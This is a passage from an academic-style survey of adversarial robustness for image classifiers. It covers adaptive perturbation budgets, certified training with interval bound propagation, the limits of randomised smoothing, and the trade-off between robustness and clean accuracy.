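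The "rising" network tests whether images need individual budgets at all. Ding and colleagues increased one shared budget from zero over the first 50 epochs, and training succeeded where it had failed with the budget fixed at 24/255. This is further evidence that Shaeiri and colleagues' gradual schedules failed on CIFAR-10 because of their particular settings. On MNIST, PGD training failed with the budget fixed at 0.45, but the shared schedule worked well, and max-margin training brought no further benefit. Ding and colleagues suspect that MNIST is too easy for individual budgets to matter.

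### Customised radii and softer labels

Cheng and colleagues' method, customised adversarial training, starts every image's radius at zero. At each update it attacks the image at εᵢ + 0.005, about 1.3/255 beyond its current radius εᵢ. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the larger value becomes the new radius, up to a maximum of 8/255. Otherwise the radius stays the same, so it never decreases. An image can reach the maximum after seven successful defences.

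The method also softens the label as the radius grows:

target = (1 − 10εᵢ) · (original label) + 10εᵢ · (random class probabilities)

At the maximum radius, the target gives the original label a weight of about 69% and the rest to probabilities drawn at random. The target depends on the image's radius, whereas in confidence-calibrated training it depends on how far a particular attack moved the image.

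Cheng and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 WideResNet reached 93.5% clean accuracy and 73.4% accuracy against 20-step PGD at 8/255. That would be an extraordinary result for 2020, since the strongest network of Bartoldson and colleagues, trained at a far larger scale four years later, reached 73.7% against AutoAttack. But the accuracy of Cheng and colleagues' network fell to 61.9% when the attack maximised the gap between the highest wrong-class score and the true-class score instead of cross-entropy. A drop this large from changing the attack's loss is a typical sign of gradient masking. A second version, trained with both losses, kept about 72% accuracy against either attack, but both are weaker than AutoAttack.

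Cheng and colleagues checked for masking. Running PGD for up to 500 steps on a smaller network lowered its accuracy by only about two points, and perturbations made for ordinary networks rarely fooled the customised ones. But more steps don't help if the loss is the problem, and perturbations made for ordinary networks transfer poorly to robust ones. The 73% should therefore be treated as an upper bound, probably a loose one. The method scored higher than PGD training and TRADES against attacks up to 0.07 (about 18/255), but those results have the same weakness.

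Neither giving each image its own radius nor softening the labels improved robust accuracy much over ordinary adversarial training when used alone. Only the combination did, so the gain, even if real, is poor evidence that adapting the radius helps by itself.

### Stopping the attack instead of setting a radius

Friendly adversarial training adapts the size of the perturbation without storing a radius. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training* defines the ideal training example as the solution to

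minimise L(f(x′), y) such that L(f(x′), y) − minₖ L(f(x′), k) ≥ ρ

where x′ stays within the budget and k ranges over the classes. The example must fool the network by a margin of at least ρ, but should otherwise have as low a loss as possible. If the network resists every perturbation that the attack finds, training uses the strongest one, as usual.

An early-stopped PGD attack approximately fits the allowed perturbation to each image. It runs for up to K steps, but once the network misclassifies the image, it takes only τ more, with τ usually between 0 and 3. With a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255, an image that the network misclassifies after three steps moves by at most 4.8/255 if τ is 0 and 6.4/255 if τ is 1.

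*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* reports training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 0.03 to 0.15, or about 8/255 to 38/255. Networks trained with ordinary PGD became much less robust beyond 0.06. Those given friendly training stayed robust at larger budgets, although the version with τ = 3 also declined beyond 0.09. Above 0.075, both methods did poorly against an attack that used a different loss. A large training budget also means less in friendly training than elsewhere, because most attacks on a weak network stop long before they reach that budget.

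For a WideResNet tested at 8/255, raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy from 89.3% to 87.0% and raised accuracy against 100-step PGD from 45.3% to 49.6%. The largest test budget was 16/255. At that budget, Addepalli and colleagues later found that friendly training was less robust than PGD training but much more accurate on clean images.

In 2020, Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner independently proposed a related method, adversarial training with early stopping (ATES), which uses the network's margin to decide when to end the attack. The paper on friendly training cites ATES as support for the same objective.

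### Budgets for batches and rankings

Two more recent methods set budgets by comparing images with each other. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks training images by the network's confidence and adjusts each image's budget from a base of 8/255 according to its rank. It also changes the target based on the budget and whether the network misclassified the perturbed image.

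*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) calculates one budget for each batch B:

δ_B = (δ / Υ) · √( average over B of ‖∇J‖₁² )

Here δ is the overall budget, ∇J is the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to the image, and Υ is a running estimate of the network's sensitivity to perturbations. If Υ stays the same, a batch with gradients twice as large gets twice the budget. Instance-adaptive training tends to shrink the radius of an image with a large gradient instead, because such an image is usually easy to attack. The Wasserstein method models an attacker who can distribute a shared budget to do the most damage, so it is not designed to protect ambiguous images.

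### Does a small radius mean an ambiguous image?

In instance-adaptive, max-margin, customised and friendly training, the network determines how much each image is perturbed. A network can fail on a slightly perturbed image because the image is ambiguous, or because the network relies on a fragile feature that people ignore. Suppose it recognises a frog by a faint background texture that an attack can erase at 3/255, while a person might still see a frog at 20/255. Instance-adaptive training will shrink the radius to about 3/255, where the texture mostly survives, so training will do little to make the network learn the frog's shape.

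Balaji and colleagues reply that the radii match human judgement. They show images with small radii that look confusing even before they are perturbed and turn into another class at 16/255, and images with large radii that hardly seem to change at that size. But they chose and judged these examples themselves. None of these papers includes a proper test, which would have independent viewers label images at several budgets and then compare the budget at which each label changes with the radius the network assigned.

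Their own ImageNet results suggest that some of the radii are too small. At 16/255, the ResNet-50 trained at a fixed budget kept the original label on 35.8% of test images, and the adaptive one on 22.7%. So on at least 13% of the images, the adaptive network changed its answer even though the same architecture could be trained to keep the original label. Some of those perturbations may have changed the true label, in which case the adaptive network was right to change its answer, but only human labels could show how many.

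Ding and colleagues offer a different defence, which is that fixed budgets neglect hard images even more. They tracked the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After PGD training at a fixed budget of 2.5, 37.8% had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training. This is good evidence that adapting the budget need not mean neglecting hard images. However, 2.5 is five times the usual ℓ2 budget, and a smaller fixed budget would probably have left fewer images with such small margins.

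They also say that a network trained with d_max at 32/255 automatically ignores the robustness requirement at perturbation sizes where it can't be met. The network's high clean accuracy is consistent with this. But the margins measure only the perturbation sizes at which this network failed, and a better network, or a person, might resist much larger ones.

Minimum budgets limit the problem. On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues never let a radius fall below 4/255. In customised training, even an image with a radius of zero is attacked at 1.3/255 in every update. These minimums keep hard images in adversarial training, but they are fixed numbers, no more tied to human judgement than an ordinary budget is.

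### Changing the shape of the region

Even a perfect radius for each image would leave the norm itself out of line with human judgement. Perceptual adversarial training replaces the norm with a learned distance. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) allows every image x′ with

LPIPS(x, x′) ≤ ε

and trains the network on attacks within that region. LPIPS is the same distance between network features that Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training uses as a penalty, but here it sets a strict limit. The region can include shifts, distortions and colour changes that are large in ℓ∞ distance but hard to see.

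*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* reports that this region closely approximates the set of imperceptible perturbations that fool a network, and that the defence generalises to kinds of attack not used in training. The approximation can't be perfect, because a distance fully aligned with human labels would amount to a perfect classifier. It also depends on the network used to compute LPIPS. Imperceptibility is a stricter standard than preserving the label, so the method doesn't directly target visible perturbations, which are the reason to study large budgets.

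Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, keep the ℓ∞ limit but protect the parts of the image that matter most. A salience map M marks each colour value as important (1) or not (0), and training uses the perturbation

δ′ = δ · (1 − M)

which leaves important values unchanged. The map comes either from people or from an adversarially trained network. In the network version, M marks the smallest set of values that together account for at least half of the total gradient magnitude.

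At test time the attacker can change any part of the image. Redgrave and Czajka trained at 8/255 and tested with AutoAttack up to the same budget. In the table, PART (pixel-reweighted adversarial training) follows the opposite rule and reduces the budget for unimportant pixels. CUB is a dataset of 200 bird species.

| Dataset and network | Method | Clean accuracy | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
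| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 74.4% | 62.1% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PART | 80.0% | 70.3% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Salience, network maps | 82.3% | 72.4% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | PGD | 83.9% | 76.0% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | PART | 78.5% | 68.7% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | Salience, network maps | 86.1% | 75.7% | 36.5% |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | PGD | 34.6% | 22.2% | 4.6% |
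| CUB, ResNet-50 | Friendly | 53.2% | 35.3% | 5.6% |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | Salience, human maps | 52.3% | 33.7% | 5.0% |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | Salience, network maps | 57.2% | 31.7% | 1.6% |

Salience maps consistently raise clean accuracy, but the evidence on robustness is mixed. On the ResNet-18, the method beats PGD training by almost seven points at 8/255, but that baseline is weak, about 20 points below the PGD-trained ResNet-18 of Addepalli and colleagues. On the WideResNet, the method scores nine points below a stronger baseline. PART improves the ResNet-18 almost as much by restricting different pixels, so some of the gain there may come simply from weaker training attacks rather than from protecting the right parts of the image.

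Redgrave and Czajka also asked 330 people whether bird photographs had been altered. People rarely noticed perturbations of 1/255, but they noticed those of 8/255 more than 80% of the time. The paper concludes that small perturbations are the greater danger, which is reasonable where a person checks the images but less so where nobody does. Participants were not asked what the images showed, so the study doesn't measure how often a perturbation of 8/255 changes the label a person would give.

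The experiments with human and network salience maps on CUB come closest to testing whether human or network judgement should shape the perturbation. The human maps covered only the bird, while the network's maps sometimes included objects such as a hummingbird feeder, which can help predict the species but doesn't determine it. Protecting these objects too gave higher clean accuracy, but protecting only the bird gave about three times the robust accuracy at 8/255. Both robust accuracies were very low. A DenseNet showed the same pattern, with robust accuracies of 6.7% using the human maps and 1.7% using the network's.

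## Guaranteed robustness at large radii

Robust accuracy measured with attacks can fall when someone invents a better attack. A certificate removes that risk by proving that a classifier's prediction for a particular image stays the same under every perturbation within a stated distance, the certified radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least as large as the perturbation budget. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

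### Surviving attacks without a proof

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show that a network can withstand an attack and still be vulnerable to a perturbation of the same size. They attacked a small MNIST network on an image of an 8, using 200 steps of PGD and ten random restarts at a perturbation budget of 0.1, and the network still classified the image as an 8. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same budget that caused the network to classify it as a 2.

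Complete verifiers do such searches fast enough to settle some cases, but their running time can grow exponentially with network size. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained an MNIST network with PGD at 0.3, and it had 93.8% accuracy against AutoAttack. A leading verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images. The network may still be robust, but nobody knows how much of the 93.8% would survive a perfect attack.

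They then trained a second network with the same architecture to be easy to verify. It had 94.6% accuracy against AutoAttack and 94.0% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. This approach, called certified training, has produced most of the progress on certificates under ℓ∞ budgets.

### Carrying an interval through a layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) follows a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. If the inputs to a layer with weights W and biases b have centres μ and half-widths r, the outputs have

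centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a unit that replaces negative values with zero, IBP does the same to both ends of the range.

Take an image with two pixel values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and a layer with two units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

Suppose the network predicts "frog" when m = 2h₁ − h₂ is positive and "deer" otherwise. On the clean image, h₁ is 0.4, h₂ is 0.3 and m is 0.5, so it predicts "frog".

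With a budget of 0.05, x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and x₂ between 0.15 and 0.25. Each unit adds the two half-widths, so h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and h₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest possible value of m is then 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is still positive, so no perturbation within the budget can change the answer.

At a budget of 0.1, the ranges widen to 0.2–0.6 and 0.1–0.5, and the lower bound on m drops to −0.1. IBP can no longer certify the image, although the network is robust. The lowest value of m that an attacker can reach is 0.1, with x₁ at 0.5 and x₂ at 0.3. IBP's bound is lower because it combines the smallest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the largest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.7, and no image has both. IBP certifies budgets up to 0.083 here, while the true limit is 0.125. In a deep network, such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

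### Why loose bounds work at large budgets

An ordinary network's IBP bounds are usually too loose to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues therefore trained networks on the bounds themselves. Their loss is

κ · (loss on the clean scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores)

The worst-case scores give the true class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. Training reduces the loss on these scores partly by finding weights that make the bounds tighter, for example weights for which the same perturbation is the worst one for many units at once.

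The bounds of the trained networks were surprisingly accurate. On MNIST, IBP alone certified 91.8% of test images at a radius of 0.3, and a complete verifier with a ten-minute limit raised this only to 92.0%. At 0.4 the figures were 85.0% and 85.1%. On CIFAR-10 the gap was also small at 8/255 (31.6% and 32.0%), but it was larger at 2/255 (44.1% and 50.0%). IBP therefore came closest to the complete verifier at the larger radii, probably because the training loss can't fall there unless the network keeps its intervals narrow.

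IBP trained networks with higher certified accuracy on MNIST than a method from Wong and colleagues, even though IBP's bounds are looser. At a radius of 0.1, certified accuracy was 97.8% with IBP and 97.0% with the tighter method. At 0.3, it was 92.0% with IBP and 73.1% with the tighter method. Some of the gap at 0.3 may come from network size, since Gowal and colleagues could not run the tighter method on their largest network.

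*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives a more general explanation based on optimisation, attributing the success of the loosest bounds to their relative smoothness and continuity. A tighter bound can change abruptly when the weights change slightly, and adversarial training has a similar problem at large budgets. Training with IBP is also faster. On the smallest MNIST network, an epoch took 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD and two minutes with the tighter method.

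Gowal and colleagues found that IBP still needs a gradual start, so they begin training with a perturbation budget of zero and raise it slowly. They got their best certified accuracy at a budget of 0.3 from a network trained with a budget of 0.4.

### Linear bounds and distance-based networks

CROWN-IBP, a 2019 method from a group led by Huan Zhang, uses IBP for the hidden layers but bounds the final scores with linear functions of the input. These functions account for several units depending on the same pixel. In the example above, both units stay positive at a budget of 0.1, so the linear bound simplifies m to x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5 and gives the true minimum of 0.1.

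During training, CROWN-IBP moves from linear bounds toward plain IBP. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched for the best settings on CIFAR-10 and found that this shift should be almost complete at a radius of 8/255, but not at 2/255. At large radii, the tighter linear bounds seem to help early in training but hinder it by the end.

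ℓ∞-distance networks avoid bound propagation by changing the units themselves. In *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021), each unit computes

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b

Each unit outputs the largest difference between its input and a stored pattern w, plus a constant. If no input value moves by more than ε, the output can't move by more than ε. The same holds for any number of such layers, so an attacker can lower the true class's score by at most ε and raise a rival's by at most ε. The prediction is safe as long as ε is less than half the gap between the two scores. If "frog" leads "deer" by 0.08, the certified radius is 0.04, or about 10/255, and finding it takes a single run of the network.

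*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) proves that a two-layer L-infinity distance net can certify every image in a dataset up to half the smallest distance between classes. It also cites a proof that IBP on conventional networks cannot do this even for a certain dataset of three points. But the two-layer network it constructs stores every training image and picks the class of the nearest one, so the result implies little about accuracy on new images.

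Training is the harder part because the gradient of an ℓ∞ distance depends on a single input value. Earlier work therefore replaced ℓ∞ with an ℓp distance and raised p from about 8 to 1,000 during training. At p = 8, a six-layer network can magnify a perturbation several hundred times, so the margin between scores no longer measures robustness. Under that scheme, only 1.6% of CIFAR-10 training images reached the margin required by the loss. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used cross-entropy early in training and gradually switched to a margin loss, which raised certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255 from 33.3% to 40.1%.

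### Certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Most recent methods combine IBP with attacks. MTL-IBP adds an adversarial training loss to the IBP loss. SABR applies IBP to a small box around an attacked image instead of the whole allowed region. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains a network on attacked images to match an adversarially trained teacher's predictions on the clean images, and adds the IBP loss. SortNet, like the ℓ∞-distance network, is an architecture that cannot magnify a perturbation.

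In the table, "retuned" marks settings that Kaulen and colleagues found with an automated search. The 2018 results come from Gowal and colleagues, and the rest from Melis and colleagues' comparison.

| Dataset and budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP, 2018 | 98.3% | 92.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP, retuned | 98.5% | 94.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SortNet | 98.5% | 93.4% |
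| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | IBP, 2018 | 98.3% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP, 2018 | 49.5% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP, retuned | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP, retuned | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |

On MNIST at radius 0.3, plain IBP with better settings matches the newest method, and Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit there. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, IBP-based methods gained less than four points of certified accuracy in eight years, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. They treat differences of less than half a point as insignificant, because repeated runs of one method can vary by that much. AD-CERT's lead over retuned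 IBP on CIFAR-10 is below that threshold.

SortNet's lead is large enough to matter, but it depends on the perturbation budget. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.9%, eight percentage points below AD-CERT's. Architectures designed to limit the effect of every perturbation may therefore work better at large budgets, although a few results on one dataset are weak evidence.

These figures may all be somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they chose settings on held-out training images instead, results were almost always worse, though part of that drop may come from having 20% fewer images to train on.

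The comparisons by Melis and colleagues and by Kaulen and colleagues stop at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy cannot rise with the perturbation budget, so if SortNet's 40.4% is the best available at 8/255, no existing network can exceed 40.4% at 16/255, and the best accuracy there is probably much lower.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for networks of any size because it never looks inside them. It starts with an ordinary network, the base classifier, and builds a new classifier from it. To classify an image x, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs the base classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p under the noise, and p is above one half, the prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

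R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. With p = 0.99, it is 1.16.

The formula describes the worst possible base classifier, which has a flat boundary between "frog" and everything else. If noisy copies of x stay on the frog side with probability p, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. An attacker who moves the image straight to the boundary lowers the probability of "frog" to one half. Any other base classifier with the same p is at least as hard to fool. Cohen and colleagues gave the first tight guarantee of this kind in 2019, according to *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020).

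Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it from samples, and the number of samples limits the radius it can guarantee. Suppose the network classifies all 100,000 noisy copies the same way. The lowest p consistent with this at 99.9% confidence satisfies p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, which gives p = 0.99993 and a radius of about 3.8σ. Using a hundred times as many samples would raise the maximum radius only to 4.8σ.

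Certifying an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10 this way requires an ℓ2 radius of 3.48, the distance from the image to the corners of the allowed box. σ must then be at least 3.48/3.8, or about 0.91, even if the base classifier gives every sampled noisy copy of the image the same label. If it is right on 99% of noisy copies, σ has to be about 1.5.

Noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.91 is nearly as large as the whole range from black to white. Averaging over 8 × 8 pixel blocks reduces the standard deviation to 0.11, so large patches of colour remain recognisable, but most details are lost. In an image only 32 pixels wide, a classifier then has little besides these patches to identify a frog.

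### How noise costs accuracy

Smoothing also blurs the boundaries between classes. Suppose images vary along one direction, frog images fill a strip of width 2w with deer images on both sides, and the base classifier is perfect. When σ equals w, the smoothed classifier still recognises 93% of frogs spread evenly across the strip. At σ = 1.25w it recognises 74%, and at 1.5w it recognises none, because more than half the noisy copies of even an image in the middle fall outside the strip. Retraining the base classifier on noisy images can widen the region that the smoothed classifier labels as frog, but the probabilities stay close to one half and the certified radii stay small.

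A larger σ therefore raises the cap on the radius but lowers accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this conflict by estimating a suitable σ for each image. The estimate must stay the same when an attacker perturbs the image, or the formula for the radius no longer applies, so the method smooths the estimator too. The paper reports strong results at both small and large radii, which no single σ achieves.

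Its base classifiers use diffusion-denoised smoothing, the leading approach in recent work. A diffusion model trained to remove noise from images cleans each noisy copy, and a classifier then labels the result. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser has 50 million parameters and the classifier has 87 million. On ImageNet, they have 552 million and 305 million, much larger than the networks that IBP-based methods train.

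The denoiser helps less as σ grows. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes a decline at larger radii to errors in the diffusion model's noise estimate, which produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier on the most damaging of these errors gave an average certified ℓ2 radius of 2.886 on MNIST with σ = 1, which the paper describes as the best so far. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) instead guides the denoising with information about the particular image, and reports higher clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet under ℓ2 budgets.

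These radii give much weaker guarantees when converted to ℓ∞. An ℓ2 radius R covers an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. The average MNIST radius of 2.886 becomes 0.10, a third of the standard budget of 0.3, at which IBP certifies 94% of digits. On CIFAR-10, the largest radius in the comparison from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* is 1.0, which converts to less than 5/255.

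### Why a better kind of noise would not help much

Converting from ℓ2 looks wasteful, and noise designed for ℓ∞ might be expected to do better. Several proofs from 2020 make this unlikely. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider any noise that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness at budget ε for every base classifier. For 99% of pixels, the average squared noise must be at least proportional to

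d · ε² · (1 − δ)/δ²

where δ is the gap between the probabilities of the two leading classes. For a fixed gap, the typical size of the noise therefore grows with ε√d, whatever its shape. Images with more pixels need more noise on every pixel, although the range from black to white stays the same.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) similarly concludes that if a method uses only the probability of the correct answer under noise, the ℓ∞ radius it can usefully certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. Gaussian noise already achieves the best possible dependence on d.

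The table applies the 3.8σ ceiling to the corner distances of several ℓ∞ budgets, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 radius needed | Smallest possible σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.91 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.40 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 6.09 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet | 16/255 | 24.3 | 6.4 |

At a radius of 16/255 on ImageNet, the smoothing noise would be more than six times the range from black to white. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the dimension by splitting an image into two smaller ones and smoothing each separately. This differs from the 2025 method also called dual randomized smoothing. With an equal split, the upper limit on the ℓ2 radius is about 2.8 times that of ordinary randomized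 smoothing, but it still falls as 1/√d, where d is the image dimension.

These proofs apply to methods that treat the base classifier as a black box. IBP and ℓ∞-distance networks use the network's weights, so the limits don't apply to them, and the MNIST results confirm that they can guarantee robustness at much larger radii. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* suggests collecting more information about the base classifier to get around the limit.

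### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays constant, which is only desirable while the correct label also stays constant. A trivial classifier that labels every image "frog" has an unlimited certified radius, and 10% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at any radius. Tramèr and colleagues used hand-edited images to show that a certified MNIST model can also be provably wrong on altered digits.

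The proof also covers only one norm, one radius and the images the verifier checked, so certified accuracy on new images is still a statistical estimate. With smoothing, each certificate has a 0.1% chance of error at the usual confidence level and applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the network underneath.

Restricting the proof to perturbations that preserve the label would solve the problem of changed labels, but a verifier would need an exact mathematical description of those perturbations, and nobody has one.

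## The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered images, and the drop in accuracy usually grows with the perturbation budget used in training. When Addepalli and colleagues doubled the budget of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy fell by another 16 points. Better methods could recover the lost accuracy if the cause is too little data or poor training, but not if it is the task itself. Researchers disagree about the cause even at the standard budget, and some of their arguments hold only for small perturbations.

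### A cost that more data cannot remove

The case for an unavoidable cost rests mainly on the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues from the first section, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose each of 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.02 times the label and noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging them reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the mean is two standard deviations from zero and the average has the right sign 97.7% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 can shift every mean from 0.02 to −0.02 times the label, which reduces the average's accuracy to 2.3%. The strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy until the budget reaches 1.

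The best ordinary classifier combines both kinds of feature and reaches 99.2% clean accuracy, but only about 10% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.04. A classifier that uses the strong feature alone has 95% of each. Tsipras and colleagues prove that nothing does much better than these two on both measures at once. For any classifier, and any budget of at least twice the weak features' mean,

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · (clean error)

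where p is the accuracy of the strong feature. With p at 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. Unlimited training data would not change this.

In this model, clean accuracy falls at small budgets and then levels off. At 0.01 the most robust classifier still relies partly on the weak features and has about 98.5% clean accuracy. At 0.02 the attacker can cancel their means completely, so clean accuracy drops to 95% and stays there until the budget reaches 1, where no classifier beats chance. Photographs probably contain features of many strengths, so a rising budget would remove them a few at a time.

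Tsipras and colleagues found some support for this in linear classifiers that tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the perturbation budget.

However, the model's conclusion depends on the assumption that the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. If that feature were always right, a classifier could be both perfectly accurate and robust. People seem to come close to this on photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks exploit fragile features that people ignore. They add that current networks may depend on such features even where a perfect robust classifier exists. With this second reply they concede much of the objection, because the cost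 would then come from how networks learn and might be avoidable.

### How correct examples can raise the error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studies cases where a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists but training misses it because data is limited. Its main example is linear regression with three features, where training picks the smallest weights that fit the data exactly.

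Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), whose correct output is 1. The smallest weights that fit are (0, 0, 1), which wrongly give the first feature no weight. Suppose we add the example (1, 1, 0), which stands in for a perturbed image and whose correct output is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has improved, but the second is now wrong. If the first feature has variance 1 and the second has variance 9 in new data, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 9 × 0.25, or 2.5, even though the added example was correct. With enough examples to determine all three weights, the error would disappear.

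On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they added labelled images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, from 2019, reports the same trend in a simple curve-fitting problem and notes that the extra data can be unlabelled. In robust self-training, an ordinarily trained network labels a large set of unlabelled images, and adversarial training then uses those labels. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this method removes the trade-off in linear regression. On CIFAR-10 it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every size of labelled training set, with the largest gains at small sizes. The experiment doesn't show that the loss of clean accuracy disappears, because that would require matching an ordinarily trained network.

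Tsipras and colleagues found a seemingly opposite trend. With very few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, and it fell behind ordinary training only as the training set grew. Both trends could be real. The gap in clean accuracy may first appear when ordinary training has enough data to use weak features, and robust training may need much more data to catch up, though extrapolating the shrinking gap to zero is still a guess.

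*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. Its experiments mostly use networks whose output can never change by more than their input does, because the robustness of such networks is easy to certify. That restriction could affect how much data they need.

### Separated classes and the toy model

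Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off is not inherent, based on the distances between images of different classes. They attribute it to networks that change their output too quickly around each image or that generalise poorly. In their experiments, the most robust methods also produced the smoothest networks but left large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES and to robust self-training narrowed those gaps and improved both clean and robust test accuracy, which is direct evidence that some of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable.

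The distances themselves are much weaker evidence, as the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues shows. In a sample of 50,000 examples from this model, as many as CIFAR-10 has training images, every pair of examples from different classes would be more than 4 apart in ℓ∞ distance. This is because two examples differ by random noise in each of 10,000 weak features, and at least one of those differences is almost certain to be large. A budget of 0.04 requires a separation of only 0.08, so the sample would pass the test by a factor of about fifty, even though the trade-off has been proven at that budget. The model's classes overlap, but a finite sample doesn't reveal it.

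### What changes at a large budget

Raghunathan and colleagues assume that a perturbed image always keeps its correct label. At the standard budget, they can cite humans as classifiers that are both accurate and robust. This argument weakens as the budget grows. Bartoldson and colleagues' human labels suggest that the assumption already fails for some images at 8/255, and if an attack turns a frog into a convincing deer, "frog" is no longer the correct label. Limited data can still cause some of the lost accuracy at 16/255, but perturbed images with wrong labels cause a further loss that more data won't remove.

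In theory, the separation argument still holds for the CIFAR-10 training images at a perturbation size of 16/255, but not at 32/255, nor for MNIST at 0.4.

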